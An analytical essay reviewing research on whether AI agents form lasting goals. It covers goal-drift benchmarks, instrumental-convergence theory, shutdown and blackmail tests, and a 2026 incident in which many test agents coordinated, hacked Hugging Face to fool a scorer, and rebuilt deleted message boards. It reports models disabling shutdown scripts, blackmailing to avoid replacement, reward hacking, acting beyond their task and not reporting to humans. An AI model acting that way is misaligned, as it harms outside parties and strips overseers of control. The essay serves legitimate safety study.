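In a second test, closer to the worry about lasting goals, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then to switch to cutting emissions. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. The other models also failed more by keeping old shares than by buying new ones.

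Arike and colleagues thought the agents that got stuck on profit were more likely continuing whatever pattern the record contained, even a meaningless one, than acting because they had come to want profit. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift rose as the strings accumulated. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

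Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using an emphatic instruction to maximise profit. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, many carried on its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

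Menon and colleagues also, in effect, tested Christiano's claim. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited its original instruction to make low emissions the goal, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

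Editing the line that states the goal doesn't always redirect an agent, which is a problem for the simplest version of the tool view. But the record still contained 15 quarters of the agent's own decisions reflecting the old goal, and the agent could have continued those without any preference for profit in its weights. In another test, where a user's message openly contradicted the original instruction at the start of the job, the same standard version of Sonnet mostly dropped the original goal. The agent therefore seems to have more trouble noticing an unannounced edit after a long run than giving up a goal.

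An always-active agent could make this difficulty worse. If it reads notes about its own past conduct every morning, a user who changes its goal in the settings may also need to clear the notes.

Menon and colleagues observe that resistance to drift has a downside. An agent that steadily follows its assigned goal is more useful, but if that goal were wrong, the same steadiness would make the agent more dangerous and perhaps harder to correct. Better scores on these tests are good only to the extent that people can still change the agent's goals.

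### Leanings that come from training

The fund experiments tested goals that the agents were given. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of training by giving coding agents standing instructions that went against values the models probably held. In one case, a file told the agent to make a payment service faster by relying on a saved login check, where a more secure program would check again. The agent then handled 12 requests in a row, and the code contained comments in favor of security. The researchers also ran the reverse, with an instruction to be secure and comments in favor of speed, and repeated each version ten times.

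GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to favour speed. By the ninth request it was disobeying in all ten runs, and its messages showed that this was deliberate. Its behaviour hardly changed when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. In a similar test on privacy, it went from no violations without the comments to almost constant violations with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaned towards privacy, though it mostly kept to the instruction about speed. Grok Code Fast 1 leaned away from privacy and sometimes exported personal data it had been told to anonymise.

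This is the best evidence in these studies that something acquired in training can outlast an instruction. General suggestibility can't explain it, because comments pushing in one direction worked, while those pushing in the other mostly didn't. But the leaning usually appeared only when comments prompted it, and some of them were forceful. One was written as a mandatory notice after outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. A human programmer who read that might also stop following the older instruction.

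A tendency to write secure code also falls short of a goal of making the world's software secure. Saebo and colleagues checked only the code that each request called for, so their results can't show whether an agent would look for insecure code that nobody had asked it to fix. They found something like the assistant's bias towards cheap seats, but did not test for the equivalent of a persistent pursuit of savings, which would count against the tool view.

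### Whether failures on long tasks point anywhere

When an agent goes wrong on a long task, it may be heading consistently for the wrong target or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a way to measure the difference. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

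For example, suppose a travel assistant should spend exactly £200 on each trip. If it always spends £250, the error is 50² = 2,500, all of it bias, and the incoherence is 0. If it spends £150 half the time and £250 the other half, the average is correct, the error is again 2,500, and the incoherence is 1. In the first case the assistant behaves as if its target were £250, while in the second it doesn't behave as if it had any consistent target other than the correct £200.

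The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Longer-than-usual attempts were about as successful as shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

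Greater ability didn't reliably make models' errors less erratic. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as erratic or more so. That second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned the correct target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

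They also argue that developers would have to work hard to produce a system that pursues one fixed objective, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a language model can behave amount to that. Soares could agree and reply that developers are doing that work because customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. Hägele and colleagues also note that small errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them. This agrees with Soares's account of the mechanism, since returning to the target after each obstacle is a form of correction. The failed runs may be those in which the correction didn't happen.

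The measurements have limits. Incoherence is a share of the error, so a model that rarely fails can have a high incoherence score, and the consistent part of its error could still be serious. All the main tasks had a known right answer and, in the researchers' judgement, a sound definition of success. The researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The boat that circled for points made this kind of error. A test made up of separate questions also could not detect a goal that the model was waiting for a better opportunity to pursue.

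The results make it less plausible that present agents' mistakes on long tasks come mostly from a hidden plan. If they did, the mistakes should favor the same outcome more often.

### Giving way to users

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested how well agents keep to their goals under pressure from a user. They built 1,072 simulated work scenarios, 67 for each of 16 kinds of failure, and ran 12 models through them. Another model, GPT-5.4, played a user who spent up to four turns pressing the agent to do something unsafe, and it also judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

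In one scenario on "objective drift", an agent had to recommend a cheap office headset that met certain requirements. The user said a stronger brand would look more professional and asked for it to be the main recommendation. DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended that brand's expensive headset without checking whether the goal had changed. Across all the models, agents failed in 67.7% of the objective-drift runs, as graded by GPT-5.4. Failure to accept an interruption was among the less common problems.

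A second judge, Llama-4-Maverick, allows a closer comparison. It put objective drift at 66.2% and interruption failure at 12.3%. Most of the interruption failures came from Llama-3.3-70B, which ignored interruptions in 91% of its runs, while the other 11 models averaged about 5%. GLM-5.1 and the two Claude models showed objective drift in fewer than 4% of runs, and every other model did in at least 60%.

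Taken at face value, the results show that most of these agents gave up their assigned goal when a user pushed and stopped when told to, which is nearly the opposite of how a stubborn agent with a lasting goal would behave. "Drift" is a loose term for this, because the agents were yielding to a person in the conversation rather than wandering from their goal during long work. When the team let 180 of the scenarios run for up to ten turns, the rate of objective drift was 62.9%, the same as with four. Failures in which small errors built up over many steps rose from 62.9% to 80%.

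Such easily redirected agents also cause problems, because anyone who can talk to one may be able to change what it does. The scenarios also tested only goals that people had supplied a few lines earlier, so a model could readily drop a headset recommendation and still keep a goal from its training that no scenario tested.

The evaluation is also unclear on whether agents accept correction, as opposed to an order to stop. With Llama-4-Maverick as the judge, agents resisted or delayed correction in 84.7% of runs, and even the two Claude models, which did well almost everywhere else, failed more than 80% of the time. With GPT-5.4 judging the same runs, this was among the less common failures. Across all kinds of failure, human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 about 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. The category includes both agents that adjust too slowly and agents that only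 pretend to comply, so a high rate could mean clumsiness or something closer to resistance.

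## Whether a lasting goal leads an AI to resist shutdown and gather resources

An agent may be slow to accept correction just because it is clumsy, but a lasting goal may also give it a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since it would do less for that goal afterward. Researchers have argued for almost two decades that agents with very different goals would share this reason, as well as a reason to gather resources. It has been harder to show how often real systems would act on either reason.

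### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess "will resist being turned off", try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, explains the reasoning using a robot whose goal is to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so by its own standard almost anything is better than letting someone turn it off. It would also play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to love draughts, so it has a reason to protect its goal. It has a reason to acquire computing time and energy because they would let it play more and better chess. None of these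 steps relies on fear or a survival instinct.

Omohundro expects any sufficiently advanced system to resist shutdown and gather resources unless its designers deliberately counteract these tendencies. He doubts that barriers would be enough, since an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental subgoal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. Most are useful only for particular goals, but Bostrom argues that a few would make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

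Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to survive if its goal "extends some way into the future", because it can do more for the goal if it is still around later. An agent whose goal ends at five o'clock has no such reason to survive until six. He also thinks that for software, preserving the goal matters more than preserving the agent, because a copy with the same goal could carry on the work.

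He allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win other agents' trust, for instance by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. Gathering resources may also not be worthwhile, especially for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors.

### How long the goal counts

A simple inequality makes the effect of duration easier to see. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Omohundro or Bostrom. Resisting shutdown pays when

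p × v × H > c

Here p is the chance that resisting prevents the shutdown, v is how much each extra hour of operation adds to the goal, H is the number of hours for which the goal still counts, and c is the loss from resisting, including effort and the risk that people will notice and take away the agent's access.

Suppose the travel assistant saves £1 an hour, and resisting a shutdown has a 10% chance of success and a cost equivalent to £20. On an eight-hour task, the expected gain from resisting is 0.1 × £1 × 8 = £0.80, which is less than the cost. If the goal lasts a year, or 8,760 hours, the expected gain is £876. Resisting breaks even at 200 hours, a little over eight days.

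Much the same is true of resources. If the assistant could spend £20 on a fare database that saved an extra 5p an hour, it would recover the cost after 400 hours. The database would save 40p over an eight-hour task and £438 over a year.

H measures how long the goal counts, which can differ greatly from how long the agent runs. An always-active assistant that spends a year on separate one-day errands never has an H above 24 hours. A chatbot with a lasting goal could have an H of several years, though it would gain little per hour if people rarely used it. We can therefore learn little about shutdown from the evidence about agents that work for a long time.

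However, a short task isn't automatically safe. If disabling a shutdown program takes one command and nobody is checking, the cost might be 10p, so even the 80p from an eight-hour task would be enough to make it worthwhile. Bostrom also describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to become slightly more certain that there were 32. If checking had no downside for it, it could go on gathering resources for more checks indefinitely. A travel assistant that treats the job as done when the airline confirms the booking wouldn't have this problem, but one that tried to make the booking as certain as possible might.

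### What breaks the inequality

Giving the agent a reason to accept correction raises the cost of resisting. If accepting correction is worth £500 to the travel assistant, the cost of resisting rises to £520, and resisting becomes worthwhile only for goals longer than 5,200 hours, or about seven months. An assistant with a year-long goal would still gain by resisting. A fixed amount of respect for correction can therefore work well for short goals and fail for long ones. To work for a goal of any length, that respect would have to take priority over the goal or grow with it.

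An agent that is indifferent to how long it runs gains nothing from an extra hour, so v is zero and the agent never benefits from resisting shutdown. Researchers have proposed designs intended to produce this indifference.

A successor with the same goal also removes most of the gain from resisting shutdown. If it would save £1 an hour too, the old assistant has no reason to stay, and if it would save £1.10, the old assistant should prefer to be replaced. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so the stronger one can take over. But the old assistant may still have reason to resist a slightly worse successor. If the successor would save 95p an hour, the old assistant gains 5p an hour by staying, so resisting is worthwhile once the goal covers more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months.

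When developers retrain a model because they dislike its goal, its successor has a different goal, so this exception doesn't apply to the case that worries people most.

The always-active products of 2026 complicate this further, because users give them open-ended responsibilities such as finding leads for a business. The user supplies such a goal, but its H could be very large. Whether this matters depends on what the agent is pursuing. If it pursues whatever its user currently wants, an instruction to stop ends the goal and H falls to zero, but if it pursues leads for their own sake, the instruction is an obstacle to its goal.

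### What Turner and colleagues proved

The inequality assumes a particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of what happens across most possible goals.

They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified mathematical models of a task. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, its actions move it between states, and each state carries a reward. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value, where γ is the discount rate. An agent with γ = 0 therefore plans only for the next reward, while one with γ close to 1 weighs distant rewards nearly as heavily as immediate ones.

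Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

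Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so it gets 1/2 per step on average, which is the shutdown state's power by this definition. An agent that can either stay where it is or move once to a neighbouring state and stay there can choose the higher of two random rewards. The higher one averages 2/3, so the agent's starting state has a power of 2/3.

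They then proved that, under certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here, "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour the alternative.

In Turner and colleagues' running example, an agent can stay permanently in any of four places, one of which is shutdown. If rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to these places at random, an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future will choose shutdown only if shutdown gets the 4, which happens a quarter of the time. They proved that avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the shuffled reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure for this example to three-quarters.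 They suggest that in Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world whose state it can see completely. Their results also depend on how much weight the agent gives the future. The general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward, and so give the distant future full weight. At the other extreme, with γ = 0 and rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent in the running example is equally likely to prefer the room with more options or the room with fewer.

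Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They say they don't formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also construct a case in which the option with more power is the best choice only a third of the time, which shows that their result isn't true by definition.

Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They showed that decision-makers tend to seek power if they are "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect them towards different outcomes. This brings the theory closer to real agents, which are rarely optimal, but the result is still based on counting possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will end up with.

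### Goals that survive training

Training rules out every goal that would have produced bad scores, so the goals that remain could be much safer than goals chosen at random. Krakovna and Kramar address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and ask what it does when it later faces a choice about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

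Their proof starts with a goal that fits the training data and swaps two of its rewards, the one for shutting down and the one for some state the agent could return to repeatedly. If neither state appeared in training, the new goal fits the data just as well. But the two states aren't equally attractive, because the agent can collect the reward for the recurring state many times and, in their model, the reward for shutting down only once.

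Suppose the two rewards are 5 and 1. If the recurring state gets the 5, the agent stays on. If it gets the 1, staying on is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.5, the total is 2, so the agent shuts down for the one-off 5. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, so the agent stays on in both cases. An agent that gives future rewards enough weight will therefore avoid shutdown under more of the goals that fit its training.

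This proof improves on counting all possible goals, but it assumes that training never covered the relevant situations. A company could shut its agents down thousands of times during training and reward them for accepting it, and many of the troubling goals would then no longer fit the training. The proof would still apply to situations unlike those in training, such as when an agent can first copy itself somewhere its developers can't reach. It also treats the goals that fit as comparably likely, and nobody knows whether real training makes them so.

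### Gallow's random agents

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study a superintelligent agent, "Sia", whose desires are completely random. His results partly support Bostrom's thesis, because Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, protect her desires from change, and give her more choices later. Gallow found no similar tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

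This leaning can be slight, because Gallow counts a bias whenever Sia is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random. With four options, a 26% chance would qualify. He also distinguishes protecting a desire from staying alive. An agent that dies hasn't changed its desires, and its goal may still come true, as when a parent who wants their children to prosper dies and the children do well.

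One reply is that the tendencies Gallow does find may lead to the others. An agent that wants to leave less to chance might stay in operation, stockpile resources, or remove people who could interfere. But Gallow points out that disempowering people could also reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

Critics also object to how he models random desires. In his model, how much Sia likes one possible world is unrelated to how much she likes another, but real goals have patterns. An assistant that likes a world with £100 of savings will probably like one with £101 at least as much, and more computing power may help it bring about either. Goals structured this way could give an AI much stronger reasons to gather resources than random ones.

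The criticism seems right to me as a point about travel assistants, but it gives something up.

Once the argument relies on goals with a particular structure, its defenders can't claim it holds for almost any goal. They have to say which goals training is likely to produce.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further than Gallow and denies that a rational agent must protect its goals at all. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to pursue a goal it has. This seems to overlook that an agent can foresee the effect of losing a goal. Someone who wants to finish a novel may know that a certain job would make them stop caring about it and leave it unfinished. Turning down that job is a way of pursuing the goal while they still have it.

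### Wanting power and taking it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows agents would pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

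Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as an argument for catastrophe. The simplest is that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, and that "power" in them means a better position to achieve one's goals, which even an agent trying to save the whales could seek.

He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd, the reason is presumably that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then we can learn little about what a sensible agent would do by counting the states on each side, as the original argument about shutdown did.

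His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about which values it could easily have had. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. We can write down the reverse preference, and many worse ones, but that doesn't make it likely that he would have had them. Similarly, a system that learned its values from reasonable training data might be in little danger of ending up with most of the shuffled versions.

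Dreamland is a strong objection to counting states, but it does not affect the inequality. A travel assistant with a lasting goal of saving money would save nothing in Dreamland, no matter how many sheep it could count there, so it would have the same reason to stay out. The objection about values applies more widely. An assistant that also cared about honesty and its user's authority would have more reason not to resist, perhaps enough to rule resistance out.

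Thorstad thinks language models are likely to have such values. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do, since a person can explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat.

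*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that instrumental convergence has some truth but may predict little in ordinary situations, where an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. The idea predicts behavior better when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost nothing that always-active agents do today, such as choosing between two hotels for a traveler, brings them close to such power.

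### Tests of shutdown and replacement

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models would let people switch them off. It gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer and told them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the program that carried out the shutdown. Several leading models sometimes disabled it, in some cases after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Depending on the model and the prompt, this happened in anywhere from none of the runs to almost all of them.

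Self-preservation is one possible explanation for this behavior, but there are at least two others. The models had a task, and shutdown would have kept them from finishing it. They also had conflicting instructions, to solve all the problems and to let the computer shut down, and may have misjudged which mattered more.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation by telling models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and those models stopped interfering. Palisade then ran its own tests with clearer instructions. Interference fell sharply in most models, though some still interfered. Confusion therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the behaviour.

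Wanting to finish the task plausibly explains much of the remaining resistance. A few maths problems give a very small H, but editing a file in a test environment takes almost no effort, so resisting could be worthwhile even for a goal that ended with the last problem. Researchers could look for evidence of a longer goal by shutting the model down after it had finished, or by promising that another copy would solve the remaining problems. If the model still resisted, it couldn't be doing so to get the problems solved.

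Palisade found that some models resisted more when the prompt told them they would never run again. This fits self-preservation better than the other explanations. But language models learn from a lot of fiction in which machines resist being shut down, and a dramatic prompt may lead them to imitate it. Resistance that comes from imitation could do just as much damage, but it might disappear under a plainer prompt, while resistance that comes from a stable goal would not.

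Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", also from 2025, used a more elaborate scenario. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with another AI and was having an affair. Many models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement, and the worst did so in most runs. Some wrote that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway, which suggests that moral understanding alone will not keep models safe.

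The researchers varied the threat and the goal separately. Some models used blackmail when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even if nobody planned to replace them. Others did so when they faced replacement but the plans didn't conflict with their goal. In some runs, the replacement would pursue the same goal, according to the emails, and some models still tried to avoid being replaced. Under the inequality, an agent has almost no reason to do this, because its successor would carry on the work. This behavior is the best evidence in either set of experiments for an aversion to replacement itself, though the models may also have doubted the emails or played the role that the story suggested.

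The researchers in this study wrote the emails so that blackmail was the obvious move and gentler options led nowhere. An assistant in a real office would seldom learn of a secret affair just as it faced a deadline, and the models may have recognised that the story was invented. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would blackmail anyone, and the researchers said they knew of no such case outside the tests. Still, the story's flaws don't fully explain why a direct order not to blackmail people reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

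Newer models have mostly done better. Anthropic has reported that its later models rarely or never choose blackmail in this scenario, and in the workplace tests by Jia and colleagues, all but one of the models usually stopped when told to. Developers may have fixed the underlying problem, or they may have trained their models to behave well in a famous scenario. Newer models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, and an agent willing to wait for a better chance to pursue its goal would pass such a test too.

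None of these experiments required a model to keep a goal from one job to the next. They show that some models will resist shutdown or replacement when they have a reason and an easy way to do so. The evidence for a lasting goal would be much stronger if an agent resisted under a plain prompt, even though resisting set back its current task and a successor was ready to finish the work.

### Why not trade with us?

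Some people wouldn't expect an AI to attack humans even if it had a lasting goal that people didn't share and enough power to pursue it. They argue that species and groups with conflicting interests usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, and that a very capable AI would probably do one of the same things with people. Humans could wipe out bees, for example, but protect them because they pollinate crops. Humans also mostly avoid jellyfish and give almost no thought to plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to attack, but also easier to find another source of energy or strike a deal. People have never made deals with ants, perhaps because nobody can explain an offer to them, but an AI could explain its offer to us.

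The argument is sound on two points. Conflicting goals don't have to lead to war, and fighting uses a lot of resources. It also fits today's agents, because an assistant that depends on its user's payment card and its maker's computers has far more to gain from being useful than from fighting.

The comparisons with animals are less reassuring. Humans have driven many species to extinction without hostility, by clearing the forests they lived in, and people who make this argument generally admit it. Ignoring people would also be an odd strategy for an AI that was still weak, because people could shut it down or train another one with different goals, whereas plankton can't threaten humans in any similar way.

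Bostrom replies that this kind of cooperation lasts only while it serves the AI's goal. He writes that if the AI expected to gain more by destroying humanity than by working with it, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Similarly, people protect bees partly because they have no cheap substitute for them.

Suppose people offer the travel assistant a deal in which it accepts shutdown and they keep saving 20p an hour towards its goal. Resisting still has a 10% chance of preserving savings of £1 an hour, which is worth 10p an hour before the £20 cost, so the deal is better however long the goal lasts. If the assistant becomes capable enough to have a 50% chance of preventing the shutdown, resisting is worth 50p an hour before the same cost, and it beats the deal for any goal that lasts more than about 67 hours. People could raise their offer, but the assistant would also have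 to trust them to keep a promise it couldn't enforce once it was off.

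## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about goals

The shutdown experiments used made-up stories, and the models may have noticed that they weren't real. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, and outside investigators later analysed what the agents had written at the time, mostly by having an AI model read it. More incidents came to light over the following weeks. None was designed to test goals, but for each we can ask what goal the agents were pursuing, who had supplied it, how long they pursued it, and whether it persisted after the task ended.

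### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, which proves that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days.

OpenAI later let two members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that on the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents would see its messages and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By the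 end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they got into its servers and copied private data.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

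### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't got its answer in the intended way. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Early accounts wrongly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

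Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check they believed the scorer ran. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

The investigators had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in access and passwords that might be useful more generally. Most agents gave several reasons. The behavior of the 66 is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted, since the agents had many different tasks and gathered resources that would help with almost any of them. They did this for a test that would be over within days, so the behavior didn't require a long-lasting goal.

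It is hard to say who supplied the agents' goal. OpenAI told them to retrieve the data by one route and said that any other route would fail. The agents pursued the data but put enormous effort into getting around the restriction. John Thickstun says such agents successfully pursue the goals they are given, which is true here only if the limits don't count as part of the goal. OpenAI attributes the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model learns in training to get a high score by a method its developers never intended. If that is right, a person gave the agents the task, and training made them ready to complete it by any available means. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar tendency when it cheated on coding tests in 2025, but it was working alone.

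The attack seems to have been only a means to an end. One of the main organisers sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task. When they found no connection, it appeared to stop pursuing the attack, but its run ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have used up its budget.

### What they knew about the limits

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. The investigators also looked for agents concluding that OpenAI wanted them to cheat, and saw none in the transcripts they checked. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

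A few agents behaved differently. One looked at what another seemed to be doing, called it malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines but decided this would be unethical, though it kept using its stolen access for other things. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request some data. A fourth, which was probably taking part in the attack, vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third obeyed.

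Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting the problem wasn't their task. Others saw no obvious way to report it and didn't look for one.

Thorstad took some comfort from GPT-4o's sensible answers about right and wrong. In these incidents, the models' moral understanding was also mostly sound, but it seldom changed what they did. Still, copies of what was usually the same model sometimes refused to join, so using that model didn't make joining inevitable. One agent's reasoning suggests that its peers' behavior mattered.

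### Agents that gave up their own runs

The group needed some information that an agent could get only by putting its own task at risk. For example, an agent might try something that could permanently break its test environment, or arrange for a message to reach the others after it had submitted its work and stopped running. The agent taking the risk would gain nothing from the result. Some of the agents that volunteered crashed or ended their own runs, and the others learned from what happened to them.

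Some of this was prompted. An organiser told certain agents to recruit others that had little budget left, and the recruiters could be pushy. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it would lose its chance of passing if it stopped early. But it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway because it had already seen the answer, and after some urging it agreed to stop: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

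An agent driven simply by self-preservation would have done the opposite and held on to its remaining hours, whether or not it could still pass the test. These agents seem to have valued running for what it could still achieve. Many expected to achieve very little, so in terms of the shutdown inequality, an extra hour was worth almost nothing to them.

That also makes the sacrifices less impressive as altruism. Most volunteers had little to lose, because they were near the end of their budgets or thought they had already failed. The agent that first proposed sending a message after handing in its work removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

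People worried about self-directed AI shouldn't be very reassured by the missing survival drive, because a goal can persist after the agent pursuing it is gone, as Bostrom's point about copies implies. A developer who watches only for agents that resist being switched off would miss agents that accept it and leave instructions behind.

### A goal that passed from agent to agent

The agent that started the message board was running low on budget about ten hours later, when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent wrote up its findings and handed them over. The new agent called it its predecessor, thanked it, and went on to organise the work of hundreds of others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to the new agent.

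The board also gave the agents a memory that OpenAI hadn't provided. Technical resets sometimes erased an agent's recent memories, so agents began to keep copies of their notes on the board. One agent found its own messages there and couldn't remember sending them.

Beating the scorer was a persistent goal of the group but not of any single agent, because no agent pursued it past the end of its own run. The goal persisted because new agents read about it and adopted it. For them it was much like a supplied goal, except that it came from other agents.

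Deleting the messages should have ended the goal if it existed only in them. OpenAI had unintentionally run a similar test. Agents had been using an earlier board in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh system, which it says erased every message, and on 7 July it let testing resume. By the next night, agents had built two new boards, and the agent that started the more popular one didn't know about the other.

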